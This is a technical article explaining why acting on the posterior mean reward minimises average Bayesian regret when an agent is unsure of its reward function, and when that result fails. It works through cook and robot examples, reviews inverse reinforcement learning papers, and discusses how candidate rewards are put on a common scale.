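# Acting on the Posterior Mean Reward and Minimising Bayesian Regret: When the Two Coincide and When They Diverge

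## The decision problem: an agent unsure of its reward function

Reinforcement learning studies how agents, meaning programs or robots that act, can collect as much reward as possible over time. Most of its theory assumes that the reward function, the rule that turns situations into numbers, is given. But people who build agents often cannot write that rule down correctly, and the evidence about it usually fits several candidate rules. An agent in this position can average the candidates, weighting each by its probability, and plan as if the average were the true reward function. The resulting policy is the mean-reward policy.

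Such a policy is often judged by its Bayesian regret, which is how far it falls short, on average over the candidates, of what an agent that knew the true reward function would have achieved. For a single decision in a world whose workings the agent knows, no policy has lower Bayesian regret than the mean-reward policy. This may not hold when the agent is also unsure how the world responds to its actions, or when it can learn before it commits. The word "regret" also has meanings other than this average.

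### States, actions and value

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with an online shop. The state describes the customer, including the contents of the basket and the customer's willingness to go on shopping. The shop's action is to show an advertisement. The customer then adds a product, carries on without buying or checks out, which leads to a new state. The transition model, T, gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each state or to each state-action pair. In the shop, the reward is the profit at checkout.

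A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. Comparing policies takes a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the convention is to discount: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total:

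V(π; R, T) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states, and E averages over the paths that π and T make possible. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has the value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while a single reward of 1 twenty steps away is worth about 0.12. A policy is optimal for R if no other policy has a higher value. An agent that knows both R and T can compute an optimal policy, for instance by value iteration. This method starts with a guess at the value of every state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the reward for the best action there plus γ times the expected value of the next state, until the numbers settle.

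The retailer in the online shop knows what profit is but may have to learn how customers respond. Here, the agent knows T but not R. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give several reasons why people struggle to specify R themselves. Turning likes and dislikes into exact numbers is hard, and an MDP requires such a number for every state and action. People also confuse immediate reward with long-run value. A state may seem good to them only because it leads to other good states, and giving it a separate reward then counts the same benefit twice.

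### How evidence becomes a posterior

Instead of fixing R, we can assign a probability to each candidate reward function. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, models the designer's true reward function as a random variable and treats the function the agent optimises as an approximation to it. The agent begins with a prior, its probabilities before any evidence. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a reward function is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if that function were the true one.

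The evidence may be a demonstration. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), assume that an expert in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(αQ(s, a; R)). Q is the value of taking a and acting optimally for R from then on, and α represents how reliably the expert picks good actions. The likelihood of R is the product of these probabilities over everything the expert did. The demonstration rarely singles out one reward function. In a four-state example from the paper, a high reward at any one of three different states explains the same behaviour. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that several reward functions can explain an expert equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations.

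Stated preferences work in much the same way. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), a person compares two trajectories and prefers A to B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))). The person therefore mostly picks the better one but sometimes errs. Each answer updates the distribution over the weights in R. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) applies a similar model to personalising AI models, using choices between pairs of outputs as evidence, and also infers how noisy the choices are.

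A hand-written reward function can also serve as evidence about the true one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt paths. She does not think of lava, and her test environment contains none. Their model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a function that produces better behaviour, judged by the true reward function, in the environment she had in mind. Functions that penalise lava and functions that ignore it produce the same behaviour where there is no lava, so Alice's omission should not count as evidence that she does not mind lava. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to a designer who writes a separate function for each of several environments, and it combines these functions into one posterior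 over the true reward function.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit all these kinds of evidence into one formula. A person picks an option from a set with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's reward), where β measures how rational the person is. For a comparison, the set holds two trajectories. For a demonstration, it holds every trajectory the person could have shown, and for a hand-written reward, every reward function the person could have written. The agent has to guess these larger sets, and a wrong guess distorts the posterior. With any of these kinds of evidence, the agent ends up with candidate reward functions and a probability for each.

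### Three actions and two candidate rewards

The smallest interesting case has two candidate reward functions, R1 with posterior probability 0.6 and R2 with 0.4. The agent chooses once among three actions, like a cook who does not know whether a guest wants fish or meat. Action a is to serve fish, b is to serve meat, and c is to serve an omelette that either guest would find passable. Each action ends the problem, so its value is the reward it brings.

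| Action | Value under R1 (probability 0.6) | Value under R2 (probability 0.4) | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| c | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The last column is the posterior mean reward, written R-bar. For action a, it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The mean-reward policy maximises R-bar as if it were the true reward function, so it takes action a.

A posterior like this one reflects weak evidence. Suppose the agent began with even odds and the guest, asked to choose between the two main dishes, picked the fish. In the formula of Jeon and colleagues, that answer has probability 1/(1 + exp(−10β)) under R1, and it raises the probability of R1 from 0.5 to 0.6 only if β is about 0.04. A guest with a β that low would name the wrong dish two times in five. A second, independent answer for the fish would raise the probability of R1 to about 0.69.

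### Regret, its average and its maximum

Regret compares a policy with the best one for the true reward function:

regret(π; R, T) = max over π′ of V(π′; R, T) − V(π; R, T)

The regret of π under R is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is optimal for R. The benchmark changes with R because the agent is compared with one that knew R from the start. In an MDP, the agent chooses its policy once, so this is the regret of a single decision even if the policy then runs for thousands of steps.

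The agent does not know R, so it cannot compute its regret, but it can compute the expected regret under its current belief about the reward function. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) defines this expectation as the Bayesian regret. For a finite set of candidate reward functions, it is the sum of each candidate's regret multiplied by its posterior probability.

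Worst-case regret is the largest regret over a stated set of reward functions, and it uses no probabilities. A minimax regret policy minimises this maximum. Regan and Boutilier trace the criterion to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it, and describe it as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the reward function that maximises the agent's regret. A minimax regret policy's worst-case regret limits how much better any other policy could have done, whichever reward function in the set is true.

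The worst case then depends on which reward functions are in the set. Those that fit an expert's behaviour form an unbounded set, and Lazzati and Metelli note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) that the worst case over all of them is infinite for every policy. The set must therefore be restricted first, for instance to rewards between −1 and 1, and it is unclear what bias that particular restriction introduces.

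For the three actions, the set contains only R1 and R2. The best available value is 10 under both, so each regret is 10 minus the corresponding entry in the table of values.

| Action | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Bayesian regret | Worst-case regret over R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| b | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| c | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

For every action, mean value and Bayesian regret add up to 10. Whatever the rewards, when the agent knows T and decides once, average regret and mean reward rank policies the same way.

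Action c has the same figure in all four columns because its regret does not depend on the true reward function, whereas the regret of action a is either 0 or 10. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, note that, in general, Bayesian regret can differ much from worst-case regret only if regret varies a lot with the true reward function.

### Other things that "regret" can mean

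Much of the literature on learning sums regret over many rounds. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and observes the reward. Russo and Van Roy define Bayesian regret as the total shortfall over all rounds, averaged over the prior. Summing over rounds can reverse the ranking of policies, because information gained in one round can improve later choices.

Suppose the cook serves the same guest 100 times and sees each time how much the guest enjoyed the meal. Serving a first has an expected regret of 4 and reveals the guest's taste. The cook then makes no more mistakes, so the expected total regret is also 4. Serving c every time has a total regret of 450, because c gives a reward of 5.5 whatever the guest's taste and the cook learns nothing from it. If the cook never sees the guest's reaction, the cook can't learn from serving a either, and 100 servings of a have an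 expected regret of 400. An agent can learn from its reward in this way only if it can observe that reward. Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction", and an agent that has to infer its reward function from human behaviour often receives no such signal.

*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) uses "Bayesian regret" in yet another sense, to mean a high quantile of the regret. The agent chooses once, using logged data, and its score is the smallest number that the regret stays within with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, action a scores 10, because its regret is 10 with probability 0.4, and c scores 4.5. With δ = 0.45, a scores 0, because 0.4 is less than δ, and c still scores 4.5.

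They also write that algorithms which maximise expected return are "not known to reduce Bayesian regret". That is a fair warning when Bayesian regret is defined as a quantile, but it would be false for the average. A reader who misses the difference in definitions could think it refutes the mean-reward policy. Here, unless qualified, Bayesian regret means the posterior average for one decision.

### Fish or omelette

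Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods for acting on an uncertain reward function by how they treat the candidate rewards. A "best-case" method adopts any one candidate that fits the evidence, which here could lead to a or b. An "on-average" method takes a, and a "worst-case" method takes c. They regard averaging as the reasonable compromise and the worst-case approach as possibly too conservative, but caution seems defensible in this example. Moving from a to c lowers mean value by only 0.5 and replaces a 40% chance of losing 10 with a certain loss of 4.5. Action a has the lowest average regret and c has the lowest worst-case regret, so the agent must choose which kind of regret to minimise.

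## Why the mean-reward policy minimises Bayesian regret

For each of the cook's three dishes, mean value and Bayesian regret add up to 10. In any MDP with a known transition model, their sum is likewise the same for every policy, because value is linear in the reward function.

### Value as visits times rewards

Let μ(s, a) be a policy's discounted visit count, the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ of a visit. Grouping the discounted sum of rewards by state and action instead of by time gives

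V(π; R, T) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. If the counts form one long vector and the rewards another, value is their inner product. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) uses this form to look for a reward function that ranks given policies in a chosen order, which makes the search a linear programme.

The counts depend on the policy, the starting state and T, but not on the rewards. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the counts that policies can achieve with a set of flow equations, one per state, none of which contains R. In each equation, the discounted time spent in a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow arriving from all states, including that one.

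A cleaning robot starts in the hall, with γ = 0.9. It can stay there forever, which gives the hall a count of 10, or move to the kitchen after one step and remain there, which gives the hall a count of 1 and the kitchen a count of 9. Cleaning the hall earns 1 per step. Cleaning the kitchen earns 2 per step if the owner wants it cleaned (probability 0.6) and −1 if the owner has just mopped it (probability 0.4). Moving is therefore worth either 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 or 1 − 9 = −8, an average of 0.6 × 19 − 0.4 × 8 = 8.2. Planning with the kitchen's mean reward, 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, gives the same value, 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, because value is linear in reward.

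### From value to regret

Write V*(R) for the value of the best policy for R, and E for the average over the posterior. The Bayesian regret of a policy π is then

1. E[V*(R) − V(π; R, T)], by definition;
2. E[V*(R)] − E[V(π; R, T)], because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages;
3. E[V*(R)] − Σ μ(s, a) E[R(s, a)], because the visit counts do not depend on R;
4. E[V*(R)] − V(π; R-bar, T), because E[R(s, a)] is the posterior mean reward.

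Only the last term of line 4 depends on the policy, so minimising Bayesian regret means maximising value under R-bar, which the mean-reward policy does. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same step, citing linearity, to prove a lemma about choosing environments.

For the robot, E[V*(R)] is 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 10 = 15.4. Staying is worth 10 under R-bar and has a Bayesian regret of 5.4. Moving is worth 8.2 and has a regret of 7.2. Calculating the regrets directly gives the same figures, since staying loses 9 with probability 0.6 and moving loses 18 with probability 0.4.

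The result also holds when the agent can run only some policies, such as those a small neural network can represent, because the argument doesn't assume that every policy is available. Among the policies the agent can run, the one with the highest value under R-bar still has the lowest Bayesian regret.

The choice also depends only on the posterior mean. A cook who knew for certain that fish was worth 6, meat 4 and the omelette 5.5 would serve the same dish as the cook who is unsure, but would have no regret. Variances, and correlations between the rewards of different states, affect the agent's expected regret but not which policy minimises it.

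Acting on an estimate of R-bar adds a limited amount of Bayesian regret. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the estimate is off by at most δ in every state, the policy that is optimal for the estimate falls at most 2δ/(1 − γ) short of the best value under R-bar. By line 4, this shortfall equals the extra Bayesian regret. With γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 0.05, the extra regret is at most 1.

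### The regret that remains

Even the mean-reward policy usually has some regret. By line 4, the amount is

E[V*(R)] − V*(R-bar)

An agent that will learn the true reward function just before acting will obtain V*(R), so beforehand it can expect E[V*(R)]. If it must act on its present beliefs, it can expect V*(R-bar). The difference is the value of perfect information. For the cook, this is 10 − 6 = 4, which is both the average gain from finding out the guest's taste and the expected regret if the cook cannot find out.

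The difference cannot be negative. Each policy's value is linear in R, and V*(R) is the largest of these values. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so its value at an average of inputs never exceeds the average of its values at those inputs. The difference arises because an agent that knows R can choose a different policy for each reward function, while an agent that does not know R must use one policy for all of them. It is zero when one policy is optimal for every reward function that is possible under the posterior.

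The cook's decision depends on p, the probability that the guest wants fish. The mean values are 10p for fish, 10(1 − p) for meat and 5.5 for the omelette, so V*, the best mean value, is piecewise linear in p and flat between 0.45 and 0.55. In that range the mean-reward policy serves the omelette, and the remaining regret is at its peak of 4.5. The policy chooses this cautious option only because it has the highest mean there. Above 0.55, the policy serves fish, and the guest's second answer, which raises p from 0.6 to 0.69, lowers the regret from 4 to about 3.1.

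Measuring the remaining regret takes more work than finding the policy. Finding the mean-reward policy requires solving one planning problem, with R-bar as the reward. Measuring its regret also requires estimating E[V*(R)], which means drawing reward functions from the posterior and solving a separate planning problem for each.

### Conditions

The result holds when

- the agent judges a policy by its average regret over the posterior, and not by a maximum or a quantile;
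- the candidate rewards share a common scale and have finite means;
- the agent knows the transition model, which is the same for every candidate reward;
- the agent learns nothing more about the reward function while it acts.

Line 2 uses the first condition, since a maximum or a quantile of a difference does not split in that way. Line 3 uses the last two. If T were uncertain, the visit counts would be uncertain too. If the agent could observe rewards and adjust, its later visits would depend on the true R, so R would influence both factors in each product. The cook who sees the guest's reaction over 100 dinners therefore faces a different problem from the cook who decides once.

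The average is meaningful only if the reward functions share a common scale, even though the algebra holds for any numbers. In 2003, Boutilier called the criterion "expected expected utility" because it averages once over outcomes and once over utility functions, and warned that decisions made with it are sensitive to how the utility functions are represented.

Mean rewards also need to be finite, because the agent can't rank policies by subtracting infinities. For example, a reward that equals 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has an infinite mean. Schwarzer and colleagues rule this out by assuming bounded rewards, together with either discounting or a fixed number of steps. These assumptions let them swap the order of averaging over reward functions and over paths, even when there are infinitely many states and candidate reward functions.

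### Penalties that do not involve the reward

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The score of a policy is

average reward − λ × KL(π, reference)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term depends on the policy but not on the reward function, so averaging over the posterior leaves it unchanged. The policy with the best penalised score under R-bar therefore has the lowest Bayesian regret, provided that the benchmark for each reward function is also the best penalised score.

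*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows that this objective has exactly one maximiser, which gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/λ). A cook with λ = 1, whose reference policy picks a dish at random, would serve fish with probability 0.57, the omelette with probability 0.35 and meat with probability 0.08. The penalty spreads the choice over all three dishes, but these probabilities still depend on the posterior only through its mean.

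*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a different rule for the same kind of training. One of its derivations treats an output with reward r as a success with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), then averages this probability over the uncertain reward. The agent therefore uses λ log E[exp(r/λ)] in place of the mean reward, and this value is never below the mean. With λ = 1, fish scores 9.5, meat 9.1 and the omelette 5.5, so the cook now serves meat 40% of the time and the omelette 1%.

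Hahami and colleagues call the rule that averages exp(r/λ) Bayesian-optimal for their success model. This is consistent with the proof, because that rule and the mean-reward rule average different quantities. Averaging exp(r/λ) rewards uncertainty for its own sake, and the resulting policy has higher Bayesian regret than the one that averages r. To protect against errors in the reward model, Hahami and colleagues favour a pessimistic version, which lies below the mean, and they describe the mean as its risk-neutral limit.

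### Where the result comes from

The idea predates its use in inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent infers rewards from behaviour. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied it to advice on prenatal testing. The tests detect chromosomal abnormalities but raise the risk of miscarriage, and patients differ in how they feel about either outcome. Doctors had been recommending testing to all women over 35, as though every patient had the same utilities. There were more than 70 possible outcomes, and asking a patient about each one in full would exhaust her.

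Chajewska and colleagues therefore treat a patient's utilities as random quantities, with a prior that can come from a database of earlier patients. To choose a strategy under this uncertainty, they give each outcome its mean utility and solve the decision problem as usual, a method they call "easy (and well-known)". They cite no source for it, so it was presumably already common knowledge. They also measure the recommended strategy's expected loss, which is its Bayesian regret, and stop asking the patient questions once it falls below a threshold.

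Ramachandran and Amir extended the result to MDPs in 2007, for an agent that has watched an expert and must choose its own policy. Their rewards depend only on the state, and a policy's values in all states form the vector V = (I − γTπ)⁻¹R, where Tπ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. Each row of the inverse matrix holds the discounted visit counts from one starting state. Because the values are linear in R, the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected value from every starting state.

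### A theorem that holds for one norm

Ramachandran and Amir's theorem goes further. They measure a policy's loss by the p-norm of its regrets over starting states, which is the p-th root of the sum of each state's regret raised to the power p. For p = 1, this is the sum of the regrets. According to the theorem, the mean-reward policy minimises the expected loss "for all p".

For p = 1, the mean-reward policy minimises the expected p-norm of the regrets, because the expected sum of the regrets is the sum of the expected regrets, and the policy minimises each of these. For larger p, the last step of the proof does not follow. The proof shows that the policy minimises the expected regret in each state, but the expected p-norm also depends on which regrets occur together.

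Two states and two equally likely reward functions, R1 and R2, are enough for a counterexample. In state 1, action a loses 0 under R1 and 1 under R2, while b loses 1.1 under R1 and 0 under R2. In state 2, a loses 1 under R1 and 0 under R2, while b loses 0 under R1 and 1.1 under R2. In both states, a loses 0.5 on average and b loses 0.55, so the mean-reward policy always takes a.

| Action in state 1, action in state 2 | Regrets under R1 | Regrets under R2 | Expected 1-norm | Expected 2-norm |
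|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| b, a | 1.1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| b, b | 1.1 and 0 | 0 and 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The mean-reward policy (a, a) ranks first under the 1-norm, but both mixed policies beat it under the 2-norm. The policy (a, b) loses nothing under R1 and loses in both states under R2, where its regrets of 1 and 1.1 combine to 1.49 under the 2-norm, compared with 2.1 under the 1-norm. The 2-norm makes this total smaller because both losses occur under the same reward function. The losses of (a, a) always occur under different reward functions, so they are not reduced in this way.

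The example fits Ramachandran and Amir's model, in which rewards depend only on the state. Each of the four state-action pairs can lead to its own end state, where the agent stays forever, with the end states' rewards chosen to produce the losses above. The agent's actions make no difference in an end state, so end states add no regret. For any given p above 1, the same construction gives a counterexample to the theorem if the number 1.1 is moved close enough to 1.

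If one instead averages the regret in each state first and then takes the norm, the mean-reward policy is best for every p, because its average regret is the smallest in every state. In the example, the 2-norm of the average regrets is 0.71 for (a, a) and 0.74 for (a, b).

The error matters little in practice. An agent starts in one state, or in a random state with known probabilities, so its expected regret is a weighted sum over states, and the proof is valid for such sums. Ramachandran and Amir's experiments measured policy loss by the 1-norm. On random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, their method had much lower loss than an earlier algorithm that does not use a posterior. When Schwarzer and colleagues adapted the theorem, they stated it for expected return and left out the norm.

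### The objection from inconsistent policies

Ramachandran and Amir also considered the most probable reward function, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. They preferred the mean because a posterior over rewards typically has several peaks, and the highest may not represent the rest. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim argued for the MAP estimate because the policy that is optimal for the mean can contradict the demonstrations. This can happen because the mean averages over every reward function with nonzero posterior probability, including those for which the expert's behaviour would have been a mistake.

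The paper's example is a chain of five states, s1 to s5, with γ = 0.9. Action a1 moves the agent one state to the right with probability 0.6 and one to the left with probability 0.4. Action a2 always takes it to s1. The true rewards are 0.1 in s1, 1 in s5 and 0 elsewhere, and the best policy is to take a1 everywhere. The learner sees the optimal action in every state and knows that the rewards in s2, s3 and s4 are 0. It has to infer R(s1) and R(s5), both between 0 and 1, starting from bell-shaped priors centred on the true values.

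The policy for the posterior mean takes a2 in s1, so it stays there and collects the small reward forever. With a uniform prior, it also takes a2 in s2. The policy for the MAP estimate matches the expert's in both cases.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues repeat the objection in their survey without answering it, although Choi and Kim's own paper contains most of an answer. A policy is optimal for a reward function R if no other policy has a higher value from any state, and each such comparison is a linear inequality in R. If two reward functions satisfy all the inequalities, so does any weighted average of them. The reward functions that make the expert's policy optimal therefore form a convex set. If the posterior gives probability only to members of this set, the mean is also a member, and the expert's policy is optimal for it. The mean can lie outside the set only if the likelihood allows for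 reward functions under which the expert's policy is not optimal.

In the chain, that set is small. If a move off either end leaves the agent where it is, taking a1 everywhere is optimal only when R(s1) is at most about 0.26 times R(s5), which covers 13% of the possible pairs. A learner that treats the expert as infallible and starts from a uniform prior would spread its posterior evenly over this 13%. Its mean rewards would be about 0.09 for s1 and 0.67 for s5. Staying in s1 would be worth 0.9, compared with 1.5 for taking a1 everywhere, so the mean-reward policy would copy the expert.

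Choi and Kim's learner instead uses the soft-max model, in which experts sometimes choose the worse action. Under the true rewards, taking a2 once in s1 lowers the expert's return by only 0.11, because the expert can start along the chain one step later. An expert with a rationality parameter of 1 would therefore take a1 there only 53% of the time, and one with a parameter of 10 about 76% of the time. Such a learner infers very little from seeing a1 in s1, the state where the mean-reward policy departs from the demonstration.

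The priors also matter. Choi and Kim's statement that the prior mean equals the true reward holds only before they restrict the rewards to between 0 and 1. Afterwards, the prior means are about 0.47 for s1 and 0.54 for s5, and only the peaks remain at the true values. This favours the MAP estimate, which is the peak of the posterior. At the prior means, staying in s1 is worth 4.7 and taking a1 everywhere is worth 2.3, so the learner starts out strongly preferring to stay, and the weak evidence from s1 does little to change that.

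Given what this learner believes, departing from the expert is the right decision. Starting from s1, staying collects ten visits' worth of R(s1), while taking a1 everywhere collects 2.7 visits' worth of R(s1) and 1.9 of R(s5), so an error in R(s1) affects the choice almost four times as much as an equal error in R(s5). The mean-reward policy loses 1.1 under the true rewards, but its average loss over the posterior is the lowest of any policy. Someone who thinks the expert knew better should change the learner's model of the expert.

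Acting on the MAP estimate has no comparable guarantee, because the estimate does not reflect how much reward is lost if a less probable reward function is the true one. Suppose that, with probability 0.6, the guest slightly prefers fish, worth 10, to meat, worth 9. With probability 0.4, the guest is allergic to fish, making fish worth 0 and meat 10. Fish is best under the most probable reward function, but serving it has a Bayesian regret of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Meat has the higher mean reward, 9.4 compared with 6 for fish, and serving it has a Bayesian regret of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

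### The gridworld and the racetrack

Choi and Kim also compared the posterior mean and the MAP estimate in experiments. They divided square grids into regions, gave each region a random reward weight from a Gaussian distribution, and showed the learner ten 50-step runs by an expert. The table compares the two estimates under the same likelihood, with results averaged over ten sets of demonstrations. "Value lost" is the regret under the true weights, and "weight error" is the distance between the estimated and true weights.

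| Grid, number of regions | Prior | Value lost: mean | Value lost: MAP | Weight error: mean | Weight error: MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 | uniform | 1.38 | 0.13 | 3.27 | 4.45 |
| 24 × 24, 144 | uniform | 0.80 | 0.57 | 5.67 | 8.46 |
| 32 × 32, 64 | uniform | 0.35 | 1.63 | 3.78 | 5.68 |
| 32 × 32, 256 | uniform | 2.24 | 1.34 | 7.89 | 10.50 |
| 24 × 24, 36 | true Gaussian | 2.21 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
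| 24 × 24, 144 | true Gaussian | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 32 × 32, 64 | true Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 32 × 32, 256 | true Gaussian | 0.90 | 0.77 | 1.71 | 1.62 |

The MAP estimate lost less value than the mean in seven of the eight comparisons, including all four with the correct prior. With the uniform prior, however, the mean came closer to the true weights in all four settings, and in one of them it lost much less value. The table therefore does not quite support Choi and Kim's conclusion that the MAP estimate was consistently better on both measures.

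Those four rows seem to conflict with the theorem that, with the right prior and likelihood, the exact posterior mean can't do worse on average than any other estimate computed from the same demonstrations. Either the result is due to chance, which is possible with ten sets of demonstrations, or the set-up departed from the theorem's assumptions.

The experiment probably departed from the assumptions behind this result in two ways. The expert followed an optimal policy, while the likelihood assumed a soft-max expert, so the learner may have put too much weight on rewards that the demonstrations should have excluded. The learner also had only an estimate of the mean, obtained by random sampling, which takes many iterations and requires solving an MDP for each sampled reward function. Choi and Kim found that this took much longer to converge than their search for the posterior's peak, and they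 list no results for the mean on the largest problems, with 576 and 1,024 regions.

On the smallest problem, replacing the uniform prior with the correct one raised the mean-reward policy's loss from 1.38 to 2.21. More accurate beliefs should not make an exact Bayesian learner worse on average, so the increase suggests sampling error or chance.

In a second experiment, the learner watched a driver on a racetrack. When the driver was slow, both estimates recovered the driver's policy. A fast driver, who valued reaching the goal at 1 and high speed at 0.1, took about 20 steps to finish. The MAP policy took 25 steps and the mean-reward policy took 33, 22 of them at high speed. Both estimates overrated speed, giving it 0.29 of the goal's weight in the MAP estimate and a third in the mean. Choi and Kim report steps rather than lost value, and this driver also values high speed, so the extra steps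 do not translate directly into regret.

The MAP estimate is therefore a reasonable substitute when sampling is too slow or unreliable. If the sampling is sound and the mean-reward policy still conflicts with an expert the designer trusts, the likelihood probably understates how reliable the expert is.

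## Putting candidate rewards on one scale and computing their mean

The cook's table gives either guest's favourite dish a score of 10. The guests' preferences don't determine these scores, and other scores that represent the same preferences can make the mean-reward policy choose a different dish.

### The unit decides the dish

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people whose choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms act as if they maximise the expected value of a utility function. A person's choices determine this function only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The unit of each person's utility is therefore arbitrary, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. We can't tell from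 the utility functions alone whether Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka, and the cook has the same problem when comparing the preferences of two possible guests.

If we multiply all the rewards in R2 by 2 or 3, a guest with the new rewards would make the same choices as before, including choices between gambles.

| Action | Mean value: R2 as before | R2 doubled | R2 tripled | Worst-case regret: R2 as before | R2 doubled | R2 tripled |
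|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (fish) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| b (meat) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| c (omelette) | 5.5 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 |

Doubling R2 changes the mean-reward policy's choice from fish to meat, and multiplying R2 by a factor between about 1.23 and 1.83 changes it to the omelette. Minimising worst-case regret has the same problem. If the cook must pick one dish without randomising, tripling R2 changes the minimax regret choice from the omelette to meat.

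Multiplying R2 by a factor affects the mean-reward policy's choice in the same way as multiplying R2's odds by that factor. For example, doubling R2 leads to the same choice as raising its probability from 0.4 to 0.57. Careful work on the posterior is therefore wasted if the candidates' units are arbitrary.

### Constants and the length of an episode

Adding a constant to a candidate reward usually doesn't affect which choice is best. If every dish gains 100 under R2, every mean rises by 40 and no regret changes, because the best dish gains 100 too. In an MDP that runs forever, a constant d at every step adds the same amount, d/(1 − γ), to the value of every policy.

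Adding a constant to one candidate's per-step reward can change the mean-reward policy when the policy affects how long the episode lasts. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.9 can dock, which ends the episode at once and is worth 0, or patrol forever. Patrolling earns 1 per step under R1 (probability 0.6) and −2 under R2 (probability 0.4). The mean reward of patrolling is −0.2 per step, for a discounted total of −2, so the mean-reward policy docks. If 1 is added to every step's reward under R2, docking is still optimal under R2, since patrolling is worth −10. But the change raises patrolling's mean reward to 0.2 per step, for a total of 2, so the mean-reward policy patrols.

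Worst-case regret changes as well, because the regret of patrolling under R2 falls from 20 to 10. Modelling docking as a state that lasts forever, and adding the constant there too, fixes both problems. Docking is then worth 10 under R2, the regret of patrolling is again 20, and the robot docks. Any rescaling method that subtracts something from the rewards must also subtract it in the docked state.

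### Anchoring on a shared best and worst outcome

Boutilier (2003) used the axioms of decision theory to determine when expected expected utility leads to sensible decisions. As Houlding (2008) explains in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, the argument treats the agent's decision as a compound gamble that first draws a utility function and then an outcome. The usual axioms justify averaging over both stages, provided that a utility of 0.7 is equally good whichever function was drawn. Boutilier ensures this by assuming extremum equivalence, which means that all candidate utility functions have the same best and worst outcomes and assign them the same two values.

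The cook's three dishes do not satisfy this assumption, because fish is the best dish under R1 and the worst under R2. But the cook can add outcomes that are not on the menu. Either guest would presumably rank food poisoning below all three dishes and a year of free dinners above them, so the cook can assign these outcomes the values 0 and 1. A dish then has value p if the guest finds it exactly as good as a gamble that gives the free dinners with probability p and food poisoning otherwise. If a fish lover (R1) values fish at 0.62 and meat at 0.60, while a meat lover (R2) values meat at 0.64 and fish at 0.60, the gap between the two dishes is twice as large under R2.

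The advantage of this method is that one could at least find each number by asking a person of each type about their choices. Its weakness is its assumption, which Houlding considers unreasonable for many problems because uncertainty about preferences often includes uncertainty about what is best. And even people who agree on the best and worst outcomes may not care equally about the difference between them.

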